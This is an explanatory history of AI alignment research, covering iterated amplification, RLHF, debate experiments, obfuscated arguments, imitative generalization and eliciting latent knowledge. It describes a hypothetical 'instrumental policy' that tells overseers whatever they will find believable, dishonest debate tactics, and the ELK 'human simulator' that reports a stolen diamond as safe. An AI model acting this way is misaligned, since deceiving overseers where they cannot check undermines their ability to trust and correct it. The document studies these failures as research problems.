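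Amplification used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training. Producing one training answer took between three and ten calls to both the model and the imitator. The researchers trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. Doubling the computation is a modest disadvantage for a method that has to compete with unsafe alternatives, as long as the ratio doesn't grow on harder tasks.

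Small errors did build up. The model was always less accurate than the assisted version it imitated. The assisted version was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than the model was at the depth below, because it needed several correct subanswers. The losses stayed small enough for learning to continue, but these tasks had lookups that were always correct and exact rules for combining answers, which a person dividing a question about transit policy would not have.

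The experiments used no natural language, and no people broke down the questions. Christiano and colleagues said their results did not show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model can learn to imitate such messy divisions. The experiments also did not test safety. They measured accuracy on questions with one correct answer, so the model had no value judgments to learn, and the researchers could not observe whether it had inherited anyone's good intentions. The experiments did show that a model can learn stably from a target that changes as the model improves, even without an external score. That was a real doubt about the method in 2018, though a smaller one than the doubts about whether people could do their part.

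### Human feedback as groundwork

OpenAI intended to move on to language quickly. Christiano (2023) recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had hoped to have a first amplification prototype with language models around the end of 2018. He first wanted to get a simpler method working, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare two of a model's outputs and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

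Christiano had worked on RLHF since he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, and he described it as a step toward amplification. Before then, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgments were too expensive to be a practical way to train AI, so they took no interest in the problems that would arise if it worked. Amplification also had to learn from an expensive overseer. In RLHF the overseer is a person without help, and researchers had to build that version before they could build one in which the overseer has help.

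By Christiano's estimate, the groundwork took about 2.5 times as long as he had originally planned. A prototype in mid-2017, built on an older kind of language model, did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then and wanted to move from RLHF to debate, started a larger team in 2018 to train language models on human feedback. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and under him the team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products.

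Some of the team, led by Ryan Lowe, then began applying RLHF to products and eventually became a separate team. Others began working on what Christiano called simple settings in which people needed AI systems to solve subtasks. Their main result was a system for summarizing novels.

### Summarizing books in pieces

A person needs more than twelve hours to read a typical book and another hour to summarize it, so whole-book summaries are a slow and expensive source of feedback. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided the work so that nobody had to read a whole book to train the model.

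A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. An average book yielded around 200 passages. The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined neighboring summaries in groups of ten to thirteen, and the model summarized each group. This left about twenty summaries, which usually took two more rounds to reduce to one. Since a passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, the model also received as many of the preceding summaries from the same round as would fit in its input.

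People supplied feedback at every level, first by writing summaries for the model to imitate and later by comparing pairs of its summaries for RLHF. A person judging a summary saw only the text the model had received, which above the lowest level consisted of the model's own earlier summaries. The researchers rewarded the model for each summary separately, so a good chapter summary earned no extra reward for leading to a good summary of the book.

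Dividing the work into small tasks greatly reduced the labor needed for feedback. Wu and colleagues estimated that one whole-book summary took over 50 times as long as one small task, so the labor that gave them about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons would have covered at most 2,000 books. But they did not train a model on whole-book summaries for comparison, so their experiment does not show whether dividing the work also made the summaries better.

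To evaluate the system, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and just over 15 percent scored a 5, which readers sometimes gave to human-written summaries too. But on average, the model's summaries were much worse than people's. They contained many of the important events but often read like a list.

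Whole-book summaries also scored well below the model's work on any single step. Mistakes at the bottom of the tree carried into the summaries above, where the model made new ones. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Ought's judges had made the same kind of error with short quotations from film reviews. In the book system, such an error could also corrupt the feedback, because a person judging the next level up saw the model's summary instead of the scene and would have had to accept the proposal as fact.

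Some information never got into the tree of summaries. A growing resentment between two characters may show only in small details, each too minor for the summary of its passage. A clue in a mystery may be left out because it seems unimportant until the last chapter. Wu and colleagues thought a learned way of dividing the text might help with some of these cases, but they warned that task decomposition might be "fundamentally limiting" for books.

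Training at the higher levels went badly too. A model trained on only the first ten to thirteen passages of each book, and on the step that combined them, did about as well as one trained on whole trees. It could apply what it had learned at the bottom of the tree to levels it had never practiced, which is a good sign for generalization. But the last and most heavily trained whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers suspected poor inputs, since people agreed less about which summary was better when the source text was less coherent. They had also tuned the largest models very little, and could not rule out a programming error or bad luck. Because the setback had so many possible causes, it is weak evidence about amplification in general, though it came at the higher levels, where amplification was supposed to show its advantage.

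Wu and colleagues called their system an instance of iterated amplification, with some differences. They noted that it could also count as recursive reward modeling, since the lower-level summaries helped people judge the higher-level ones. The system used less of the 2018 loop than the toy experiments had.

| Part of the loop | Algorithmic tasks (2018) | Book summaries (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Who divides the task | A hand-written program, then a network that imitates it | A fixed program that cuts up the text |
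| What the model learns from | Answers that it helped to produce | People's summaries and comparisons |
| What earlier models contribute | Answers to subquestions | Summaries of shorter passages |
| Distillation into one step | Yes | No |

The missing distillation step would have trained a model to summarize a whole book directly. Wu and colleagues left it out because their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and because most of the computation went into the lowest level, where distillation would save little. The token limit also ruled out a design much closer to amplification, in which a person would have judged a summary against the book itself, using the model's lower-level summaries as an aid and checking the original text when something looked doubtful. The researchers found this design appealing and thought it might have reduced the buildup of errors, but it would also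 have complicated their software and made the judges' work harder.

OpenAI's book-summarization system kept decomposition and human judgment but dropped the repeated distillation that was meant to make a model more capable than its overseers. The project was the first at OpenAI to apply the idea to natural language and involve real people. Because people can read books and judge the summaries themselves, it could not show whether the method works on tasks that nobody can judge.

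### Why plain human feedback took over

RLHF required much less work from its users. A person reads two complete answers and picks one, without having to work out how to divide the question. This takes a few minutes when the task is following an instruction or summarizing a page. The book project itself produced evidence that such comparisons are efficient. On the lowest-level passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries, even though each comparison took about a third as long as writing a summary.

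OpenAI also used the method directly in its products, including InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Its contribution to ChatGPT's success is disputed. In a comment on Christiano's essay, a critic argued that RLHF was practically the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. Christiano replied that OpenAI had improved the underlying model a good deal since GPT-3, that the public could now talk to it directly, and that supervised training on good conversations would have had much the same effect as RLHF. Either way, OpenAI trained the model on complete answers and had no commercial reason to decompose tasks.

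The problem that amplification was meant to solve remained after RLHF succeeded. Christiano still expected plain RLHF to have problems where people cannot judge the consequences of a model's actions. In 2023 he still wanted researchers to improve the feedback by combining human and AI work, and he considered debate and recursive reward modeling plausible ways to align systems somewhat more capable than people.

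He attributed the lack of progress to the models being too weak. He had expected debate and decomposition to start working in interesting ways with models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller members of the GPT-3 family, and later judged that he had been "off by about 2 orders of magnitude". He wrote that most of the methods that were supposed to follow RLHF did not work very well with GPT-3 and seemed to begin working only afterward. Elsewhere he said his main regret was working on them prematurely with GPT-3.

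An explanation based on scale is convenient for proponents because it lets them keep the theory and blame the timing. It fits the book project, whose models could read only a few pages at once and misread scenes as a result. It explains the loss of information between chapters less well, because a stronger model working from the same fragments might still lack that information.

Commercial success probably also drew people and attention away from amplification. Part of Christiano's team moved into product work, which supports this inference but does not prove it. Christiano did not describe OpenAI as choosing RLHF over amplification, and in his account the team that refined RLHF went on to the book project.

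### New leadership and AI-written critiques

By the time the book paper appeared in September 2021, much of the original group had left OpenAI. Irving was at DeepMind. Dario Amodei, who had co-written the 2018 paper and managed Christiano, left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. His departure is no evidence about the method, since he was responsible for a great deal of other research. Christiano left at the start of 2021 "to return to focusing on theory". By that December, when he appeared on AXRP, he was working at the Alignment Research Center and had found theoretical limits on amplification that did not depend on the size of the models.

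Jan Leike took over the team. According to Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he had spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modeling. This background may explain why the team's next major project helped people judge answers rather than trying to build answers from parts. The book project, which lists both him and Christiano as managers, is also a possible explanation. But neither man attributed the change of method to the change of leader.

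In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to point out flaws in written answers. William Saunders had previously worked at Ought. The researchers reasoned that a person who cannot find an error may still be able to confirm it once it is pointed out. In one example, a story's narrator praises a humble king, and the model's summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom. The model's critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader can confirm this from the story's last line, which names "Minecraft Steve".

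The researchers collected more than 6,000 questions about short stories and articles, each asking for a summary of one aspect of the text. They trained a single model to imitate people writing the summaries, judging whether a summary had flaws, describing a flaw, and revising a summary in response. Then they asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model.

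People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws, in roughly the same time per flaw. To check whether the model had persuaded people to accept false complaints, the researchers also included summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden an error. People found the hidden error 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without. The writers of these summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted complaints valid and 73 percent of the unassisted ones, so the critiques had not made people much more likely to accept false complaints.

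This is better evidence for assisted judgment than anything Ought had obtained from its claim trees. But the task was easier. Most people could do it alone in about ten minutes with the whole text in front of them, so the critiques mainly compensated for lack of care. The largest gains were in spotting minor omissions. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that the results might not carry over to tasks that people find difficult. They had also trained the model only by imitation, and a critic rewarded for convincing people might learn to convince them of falsehoods.

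A less encouraging result of the study was that the model could apparently detect some problems that its critiques did not mention, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. The researchers had the model write two answers to the same question and used two methods to pick the better one. One relied on the model's own estimate of whether an answer had flaws. The other relied on its critiques, with a person checking whether each critique was valid and how serious it was. On the summaries, the model's own estimate picked better answers than the critiques did. On two of four artificial tasks, arithmetic and reading comprehension, the critiques did better.

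The gap on summaries may be smaller than it appears, because a model might recognize a careless contributor's writing style and rate the answer lower without detecting any particular mistake. But if some of the gap is real, a person relying on critiques would miss problems that the model had in some sense detected. Saunders and colleagues said this might be a core difficulty of alignment and that their approach did not address it.

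As in iterated amplification, models helped people supervise models, but the critiques provided only one layer of help, with no tree of subquestions. The researchers did not use the assisted judgments to train the model to write better summaries. They proposed doing that next and then adding critics of the critics, which would have made the process recursive again.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then have that system do much of the remaining work.

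AI-assisted evaluation, which OpenAI called scalable oversight, was central to this plan. The announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), also proposed studying how models generalize to tasks people cannot supervise, automating searches for bad behavior and dangerous internal workings, and running tests in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Leike said that for many tasks, including alignment research, "evaluation is easier than generation". If so, people with AI help could check research they could not have produced.

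The critique study had already listed exceptions to this principle. To judge a proposal on climate change, for example, people might have to answer economic questions as hard as the original one. An AI assistant could help with those only if somebody could evaluate its answers.

In 2023, a reader asked why interest in amplification and debate seemed to have faded. A researcher involved in OpenAI's project guessed that people had tired of toy tasks and experiments without AI, and that language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. The team had tried a little of this in the early days of GPT-4. It still expected to rely heavily on scalable oversight to align a roughly human-level AI researcher.

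Christiano thought Leike's plan resembled iterated amplification in its use of decomposition and its repeated training of smarter models, but that its argument for safety was different. Iterated amplification depended on HCH's endless tree of people giving good answers, while Leike's plan depended on whether a team of weaker systems and people could catch a stronger system trying to deceive them. A person could therefore reject that assumption about HCH, the most contested in the older agenda, and still support Superalignment.

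OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year, after Sutskever and Leike left the company in May 2024. In the *TIME* profile *Jan Leike*, Booth (2024) reported that Leike accused OpenAI of failing to give the team the computing power it needed, despite the company's public promise. Leike was complaining about resources, not about assisted evaluation, which he went on to study at Anthropic.

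## Two limits on amplification identified in 2020

While OpenAI's language models were still too weak to test amplification well, Christiano was looking for cases in which it would fall short even with strong models. He described one in June 2020. Experiments on debate led him and Beth Barnes to another, which they published that December.

### What a model knows but does not report

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) begins with a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Engineers can train it by comparing its predictions with her actual words. To predict well, the model may form a detailed picture of her thoughts, but the training does not make it describe that picture.

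Christiano called information accessible if people can check it directly, at least once during training, using other things they can check. He also counted information as accessible if the simplest model that answers the checkable questions happens to provide it too. For example, a model that forecasts tomorrow by simulating physics might forecast next year by running the simulation for longer. He was unsure how often such transfer would happen. He called all other information inaccessible. People may be unable to check whether an intruder controls a computer, even though they can check what its screen shows. They also can't always tell whether a convincing argument is correct.

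*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the idea with a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. A network trained on a few hundred days of observations might predict the planets' positions accurately, but people would still have no theory of why the planets move as they do. Christiano worried more about intuitions than about scientific theories, which are usually simple. For example, an experienced programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain, but their only justification may be that such feelings have usually been right.

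Suppose Alice owns a company that supplies parts to a manufacturer, and the manufacturer asks an amplified system whether to press her for a lower price. H, the person at the top of the tree, asks the helpers how much a discount would save, what Alice has said about prices, and whether she would agree. The helpers correctly predict that she would, and H recommends pressing her.

H also needs to know how much the demand would reduce Alice's goodwill. A model given years of Alice's messages may represent her resentment, because it helps to predict how curtly she will reply. But H cannot check a claim about her feelings, and they may matter only in an emergency that the training never covered. H can ask a helper whether she would resent the demand, but the helper learned by imitating an amplified team, so it gives the judgment that such a team could reach from evidence its members can state.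 If the better judgment depends on thousands of small cues that nobody can put into words, no one in the tree produces it, and distillation cannot copy it. Another round of amplification only adds more helpers who reason from the same evidence.

The manufacturer might instead try to train the model to report what it has learned. Engineers could reward correct answers to the questions they can check and require the other answers to be plausible and consistent. A model could meet these requirements honestly, by translating its picture of Alice into words. It could also meet them by predicting which answers the engineers will approve, which Christiano called the instrumental policy. A model following this policy gives true answers where the engineers can check, and elsewhere gives whatever they will find believable, such as that Alice does not mind.

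Christiano thought the instrumental policy might be simpler to learn, because it reuses what the model already understands about people, including its trainers, whereas honest reporting needs extra machinery for describing thoughts. A weak model following the instrumental policy would predict its trainers' reactions badly and score worse than an honest one. By about human level, he expected the instrumental policy to score at least as well. The truth also sometimes looks slightly wrong to the people doing the scoring, which can lower an honest model's score.

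So far the manufacturer has only made a poor decision. Christiano argued that inaccessible information becomes a safety problem only if people care about the hidden facts, those facts give an advantage to whoever can use them, and some AI system can use them to gain influence. The manufacturer does care, because it wants Alice's goodwill and not just polite emails. To show the advantage, he described a company run entirely on tests of things it could easily measure. It would use up whatever it could not measure, including its customers' goodwill and its ability to do research.

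The remaining condition involves a less scrupulous competitor that trains its system only to increase revenue, which is easy to measure. If that system keeps pursuing revenue over years as it did over minutes, it can use what it knows about Alice's resentment to win her business without explaining its reasoning to anyone. Over many such decisions, it gains resources that the amplified system loses. The contest is uneven because people need their system to use its knowledge for their own long-term good, while a dangerous system needs only some long-term goal that its training happened to let it use its knowledge for and that influence helps achieve.

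The argument is mainly about competitiveness, because the amplified system in this story loses by having less knowledge and never acts against its users. The argument also concerns safety within the method if engineers distill by reward instead of imitation, since a model trained to score well with its overseer could learn the instrumental policy.

Christiano acknowledged that the argument was informal and might have gaps. People may be able to justify most interesting conclusions by explicit reasoning, or find measurable substitutes that are good enough. He was skeptical of both in the long run but did not know how soon the problem would arise or how bad it would be. Researchers might also learn enough about a model's internals to tell honest reports from instrumental ones. One reader was more pessimistic and thought any method of unlocking the hidden knowledge would either reduce performance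 or make the system vulnerable to a new kind of attack, so safe systems would always be at some disadvantage.

Christiano concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be enough by itself as AI systems grew more capable. But he knew of no approach that handled inaccessible information better, and he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy. When a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic about it, he said the essay did not reflect a change in his view. He was trying to identify the hardest cases for amplification, which he suspected would be hard for other strategies too.

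### Debates about floating ice

Inaccessible information limits amplification when nobody can state the reasons for a conclusion. The other limit applies even when a complete argument exists and people can understand every step.

One limit emerged from debates between people, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 and described in *Writeup*. Two people who understood a question argued about it before a judge who did not. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other tried to win with a worse one. If the team could find rules that let laypeople get the truth out of experts, it could use similar rules to train a model with more expertise than any judge.

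The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. It set the target this high because it was looking for rules that gave honesty a clear advantage, not a small statistical edge.

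In the early debates, the two sides exchanged messages of up to 350 characters, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable. Dishonest debaters evaded scrutiny by pretending not to understand a question, answering it with another, or framing the problem misleadingly and then making claims that were individually true.

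The researchers responded by restricting the debate format. Each debater made a short argument of two to four claims, and the opponent raised objections. The next round covered only one disputed claim, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. Dishonest debaters then used ambiguous terms. In a debate about a melting iceberg, one used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending one claim and the ice with its air bubble when defending another. A judge who saw only one of the claims could not notice the switch.

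To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy has not seen the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning turns out to be convenient and has to commit to one or contradict itself. People can't be copied, so the human debaters either went back and replayed the debate or, in another version, called in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

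The team also had to decide who would choose the next claim to examine. As Barnes explained to AXRP, a judge who does not understand the subject can only guess which of two accusations is true, but the debaters know. The rules therefore let a debater give up a small part of their score to choose the claim. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will regain those points by exposing it, while a dishonest one who keeps giving up points will find no mistake.

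This rule assumes that the honest debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes found an exception while playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. For the honest side, she argued that without friction the water must go equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water farther. Barnes was fairly sure the second argument was wrong, but she could not find the faulty step.

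### An argument with one hidden flaw

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they could apparently construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They called these "obfuscated arguments". Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can say which step is wrong. The honest debater can only answer that each step has a small chance of being mistaken.

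A dishonest debater needs no special insight to build one. To defend a false answer F, the debater picks a related statement A that has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

(1) A is true.

(2) If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, claim 2 is false because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. If A is false, claim 1 is false, and claim 2 counts as true in logic because its condition is never met. The debater does not know which case holds. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with a new even-odds statement, which doubles the number of claims each round. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. As far as either debater can tell, any given claim has a 1,023/1,024 chance of being true, or about 99.9 percent.

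An honest argument can look much the same. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 independent claims, each 99.9 percent likely. The chance that all of them hold is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

There is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the claims is false, but nobody can tell which. For the conclusion to be 99 percent likely, each claim would have to be about 99.999 percent likely. At each step, the judge would then have to distinguish a claim that is 99.999 percent likely from one that is 99.9 percent likely, in a subject the judge does not understand.

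Random checks help very little. A judge who checks one of the 1,024 claims in the obfuscated argument has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding the false one, and a judge who checks 100 still misses it about nine times in ten. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument whose steps look fine, one debater who vouches for it, and another who insists it must contain a mistake somewhere.

The honest physics arguments were long enough for this to matter. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and the trees already had more than twenty claims, with most branches unfinished. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favor the honest side at the end of a branch, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. They had already used a short test to select judges who were careful but not experts. Judges had to get all five critical-reasoning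 questions right but miss at least one easy physics problem.

The honest debater can complain that the argument looks suspicious, but has trouble explaining why. A physicist may have learned from many problems that reasoning about energy is usually cleaner than adding up forces, but a layperson cannot check that experience during a debate. Obfuscated arguments therefore raise the same concern about intuitions that Christiano had in June.

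*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same gap in terms of computation. A model may reach an answer by a short calculation that another AI system could check, while the version a person could check is too long for the model to write out. Debate was meant to let people trust the long version by following a single path through it.

The original theory had encouraged this hope. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) drew on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In an idealized debate, a judge with limited time can get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Adding cross-examination extended the result to NEXP, which includes problems whose supporting arguments are exponentially long. Both proofs assume debaters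 with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited too, judges can trust only answers to problems in MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and a judge to check.

Irving and others had raised this theoretical concern years earlier. Barnes and Christiano added informal evidence that people could produce such arguments in ordinary language, on ordinary physics questions, without any obvious sign of trickery. In April 2021 Barnes told AXRP that the team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that people could get good at making them, but had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. The team also had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. The experiments make the problem credible, but they do not measure how often it would cause a debate to fail.

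### Why trees have the same limit

The finding also applies to amplification, even though amplification has no dishonest debater, because a person can divide a question badly without meaning to. When a reader asked about the connection, one of the researchers replied that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. The resulting tree of questions gives a wrong answer, and the overseer cannot always tell it from a good tree without expanding the whole tree.

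Barnes and Christiano's simplest example shows how this could happen. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that are extremely hard to find. Suppose H wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. One good approach is to ask for the result of a standard test that detects composite numbers without factoring them, and for a proof that the test works. H might instead divide the range of possible factors in half, ask whether each half contains one, and have the helpers keep dividing.

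The model cannot factor RSA-2048, but "no factor" is the correct answer for almost every small range. Training samples only some of the possible questions, so it would almost never include a range that contains a factor. The model would learn to answer "no factor" every time. H would combine two such answers at each level, and the tree would conclude that RSA-2048 is prime, even though every step anyone was likely to inspect would be correct.

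Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so failing to find a factor proves little. With the physics arguments, a judge had no similar reason to discount a failure to find the flaw.

Unpacking the tree would reveal the error, but distillation is meant to avoid unpacking it, so the overseer has to trust answers from levels that nobody has inspected. That trust is reasonable if the tree is small enough for the model to find a single flaw, or if a false conclusion would require many flaws. If 100 of 1,000 supporting claims had to be false, 30 random checks would find at least one of them about 96 percent of the time. The danger is greatest when the tree is large and its conclusion depends on every step.

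The researcher who sketched this extension to amplification promised a fuller post about it. A reader later looked for the post, could not find it, and asked whether the problem explained why interest in the method had declined. The case against trees is plausible, but its proponents developed it much less fully than the case against debate.

### How far Christiano changed his mind

Christiano's clearest account of what these arguments meant for his plan is a comment from November 2021. A reader of his introductory series on iterated amplification had noticed that many of its articles dated from 2018, and asked under the preface whether anyone was still pursuing the idea.

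He answered that it was still a plausible way to train AI systems more capable than people, although nobody had fully worked it out. He now thought there were limits on what such systems could do, citing inaccessible information and obfuscated arguments. A tree could still be arbitrarily large compared with the human overseer, but the models' capability seemed to limit its size.

Barnes and Christiano had previously hoped that amplification and debate could establish any conclusion with an argument that people could follow step by step, even if the whole argument was enormous. After 2020, they thought the arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training. A capable model might check all 364 consultations in the transit example, but a tree with three branches at every step and thirty levels has about 206 trillion questions at the bottom. A stronger model raises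 the limit on size but doesn't remove it, because it will also have learned things that it cannot justify within the new limit.

Christiano wrote that he had discussed some of these issues before 2018 but had not known whether they would require minor adjustments or fundamental changes. By 2021 they had led him to imitative generalization, in which people answer new questions using a set of hypotheses that they find reasonable and that fits the data. He described this as continuous with iterated amplification, with very similar assumptions and basically the same ceiling, HCH. His comment is evidence that he was revising the plan, and in it he does not call the earlier version a mistake.

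Christiano's reasons for revising it also reflect an unusually strict standard. He would propose a training strategy, look for any plausible situation where it would lead to catastrophe, then look for a strategy that also handled that situation. He contrasted this with research on recursive reward modeling, which could also fail, though perhaps only long after AI had transformed the world. He was not comfortable relying on failure coming that late in his own work, but he called this a methodological choice and said most people cared more about whether a method works in practice. Someone with that standard could accept both of his arguments and still want to build amplified systems.

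Neither argument gives a reason to expect amplification to fail when people can state the relevant evidence and the model can find any flaw in the reasoning. An overseer could also avoid these failures by accepting only conclusions with short arguments or plenty of independent support. That would leave many true conclusions unproved, which would reduce usefulness more than safety.

This caution is hard to practice because nothing marks the point at which a tree becomes too large to trust. An overseer who misjudges that point may confidently accept a wrong answer. How much the limits matter also depends on how many important questions lie beyond them. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions do, but did not measure how many. Later researchers proposed debate rules that avoid part of the problem for arguments that do not depend on tiny changes in probability.

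Barnes and Christiano thought further progress was more likely to come from theory or machine-learning experiments than from more debates between people. By April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate.

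## Christiano's move to eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 to 2026

In July 2020, before he and Barnes published their findings on obfuscated arguments, Christiano proposed a fix, a training strategy called "learning the prior" that Barnes later presented as imitative generalization. It made him more optimistic about amplification and debate than he had been in June, when he published his essay on inaccessible information. By the end of 2021 he had found a case where this strategy failed too, and that case had become the main subject of a new organization.

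### Hypotheses that people find plausible

A neural network trained on one kind of example may go wrong on another. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, illustrated this with photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in the labeled photos stands on snow, but some huskies in a new set stand on grass. A network might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that any photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labeled photos equally well, and ordinary training may not favor the first, even though a person would do so immediately.

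Imitative generalization tries to build this human sense of what is plausible into the training. It searches for the hypotheses z that maximize

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

In the example, xᵢ is a labeled photo, yᵢ is its label, and z is a text explaining how to recognize each breed. P_H(z) is the probability a person gives the text before considering the photos. P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability the person gives the label after looking at the photo and assuming the text is true. The symbol Σ sums the logarithms of these label probabilities over all the labeled photos.

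Suppose there are 50 photos, and a person using either rule would give each correct label a probability of 0.9. With natural logarithms, the sum is 50 × log 0.9 ≈ −5.3 for both rules. If the person gives the wolf-like-dog rule a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the white-pixel rule 1 in 100,000, the totals are −4.6 − 5.3 = −9.9 and −11.5 − 5.3 = −16.8, so the wolf-like-dog rule has the higher total. The data can also outweigh the prior. If the wolf-like-dog rule gave each correct label a probability of only 0.75, its total would fall to −19.0, below the white-pixel rule's −16.8.

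People cannot score every possible text, so engineers train models to predict both kinds of judgment. Once the search has found the best text, people use it to label some of the new photos, and a final model learns to copy their labels. People decide how to generalize from huskies on snow to huskies on grass, and each model only has to answer the kind of question it was trained on.

This does not rule out rare disasters. A reader of Christiano's proposal imagined a model that learns from some number of human answers and then answers ten times as many questions. If the model gives a catastrophic answer once in 100,000 times, it has about a 90 percent chance of giving none in 10,000 training questions, but a 63 percent chance of giving at least one in the next 100,000. Christiano agreed that the method controls only average quality and that engineers would need something else for failures too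 rare to appear in training.

### Hypotheses too large to read

A few pages may be enough for identifying dogs, but competing with ordinary training requires everything a large network could learn from the same data. Christiano imagined z as a library of facts and methods, perhaps trillions of words long, which a second network would store and produce in parts on request. Nobody could read it all, judge its plausibility as a whole, or work out unaided what it implied about a new question.

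He proposed using amplification or debate for both judgments. Two models might argue about what the library implies for a particular photo, each citing a few short passages, and the person would read only those passages. This made amplification harder because, although people can consider each photo separately, the plausibility of the whole library may depend on how any of its parts interact, so judging it does not divide neatly into subquestions. One partial remedy was to have the overseer judge only whether a change made the library more or less plausible.

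Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes considered a blind person who has to label photos from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to find edges and shapes from calculations on individual pixels. She suggested that z could instead be a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The blind person could run the network, see which neurons responded, and identify a husky without understanding how each neuron worked.

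The notes would also have to be true. A note that called the snow detector a husky detector would fit the labeled photos just as well as a correct one. A person might catch the mistake by noticing that the supposed husky detector responded to snow without contribution from ears, tail or fur. But Barnes did not know whether any set of notes could give people access to everything a network had learned. If none can, the search may return an opaque network that predicts very well, and people still cannot find out what it knows. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a later analysis, called it an understatement to say that the proposal had some details left to work out.

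### The diamond in the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including what people cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's many security devices. Its predictor works out what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people.

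Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a robber take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor has to account for the screen to predict the video correctly, but the people judging the video see only a diamond.

Engineers could add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can tell what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on these cases. One, which Christiano and colleagues called the direct translator, translates the predictor's picture of the room into human terms and answers honestly. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that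 answer. When the video fools the person into thinking the diamond is safe, the human simulator reports that it is safe.

The human simulator follows a version of the instrumental policy Christiano described in 2020, and in training it scores at least as well as the honest reporter.

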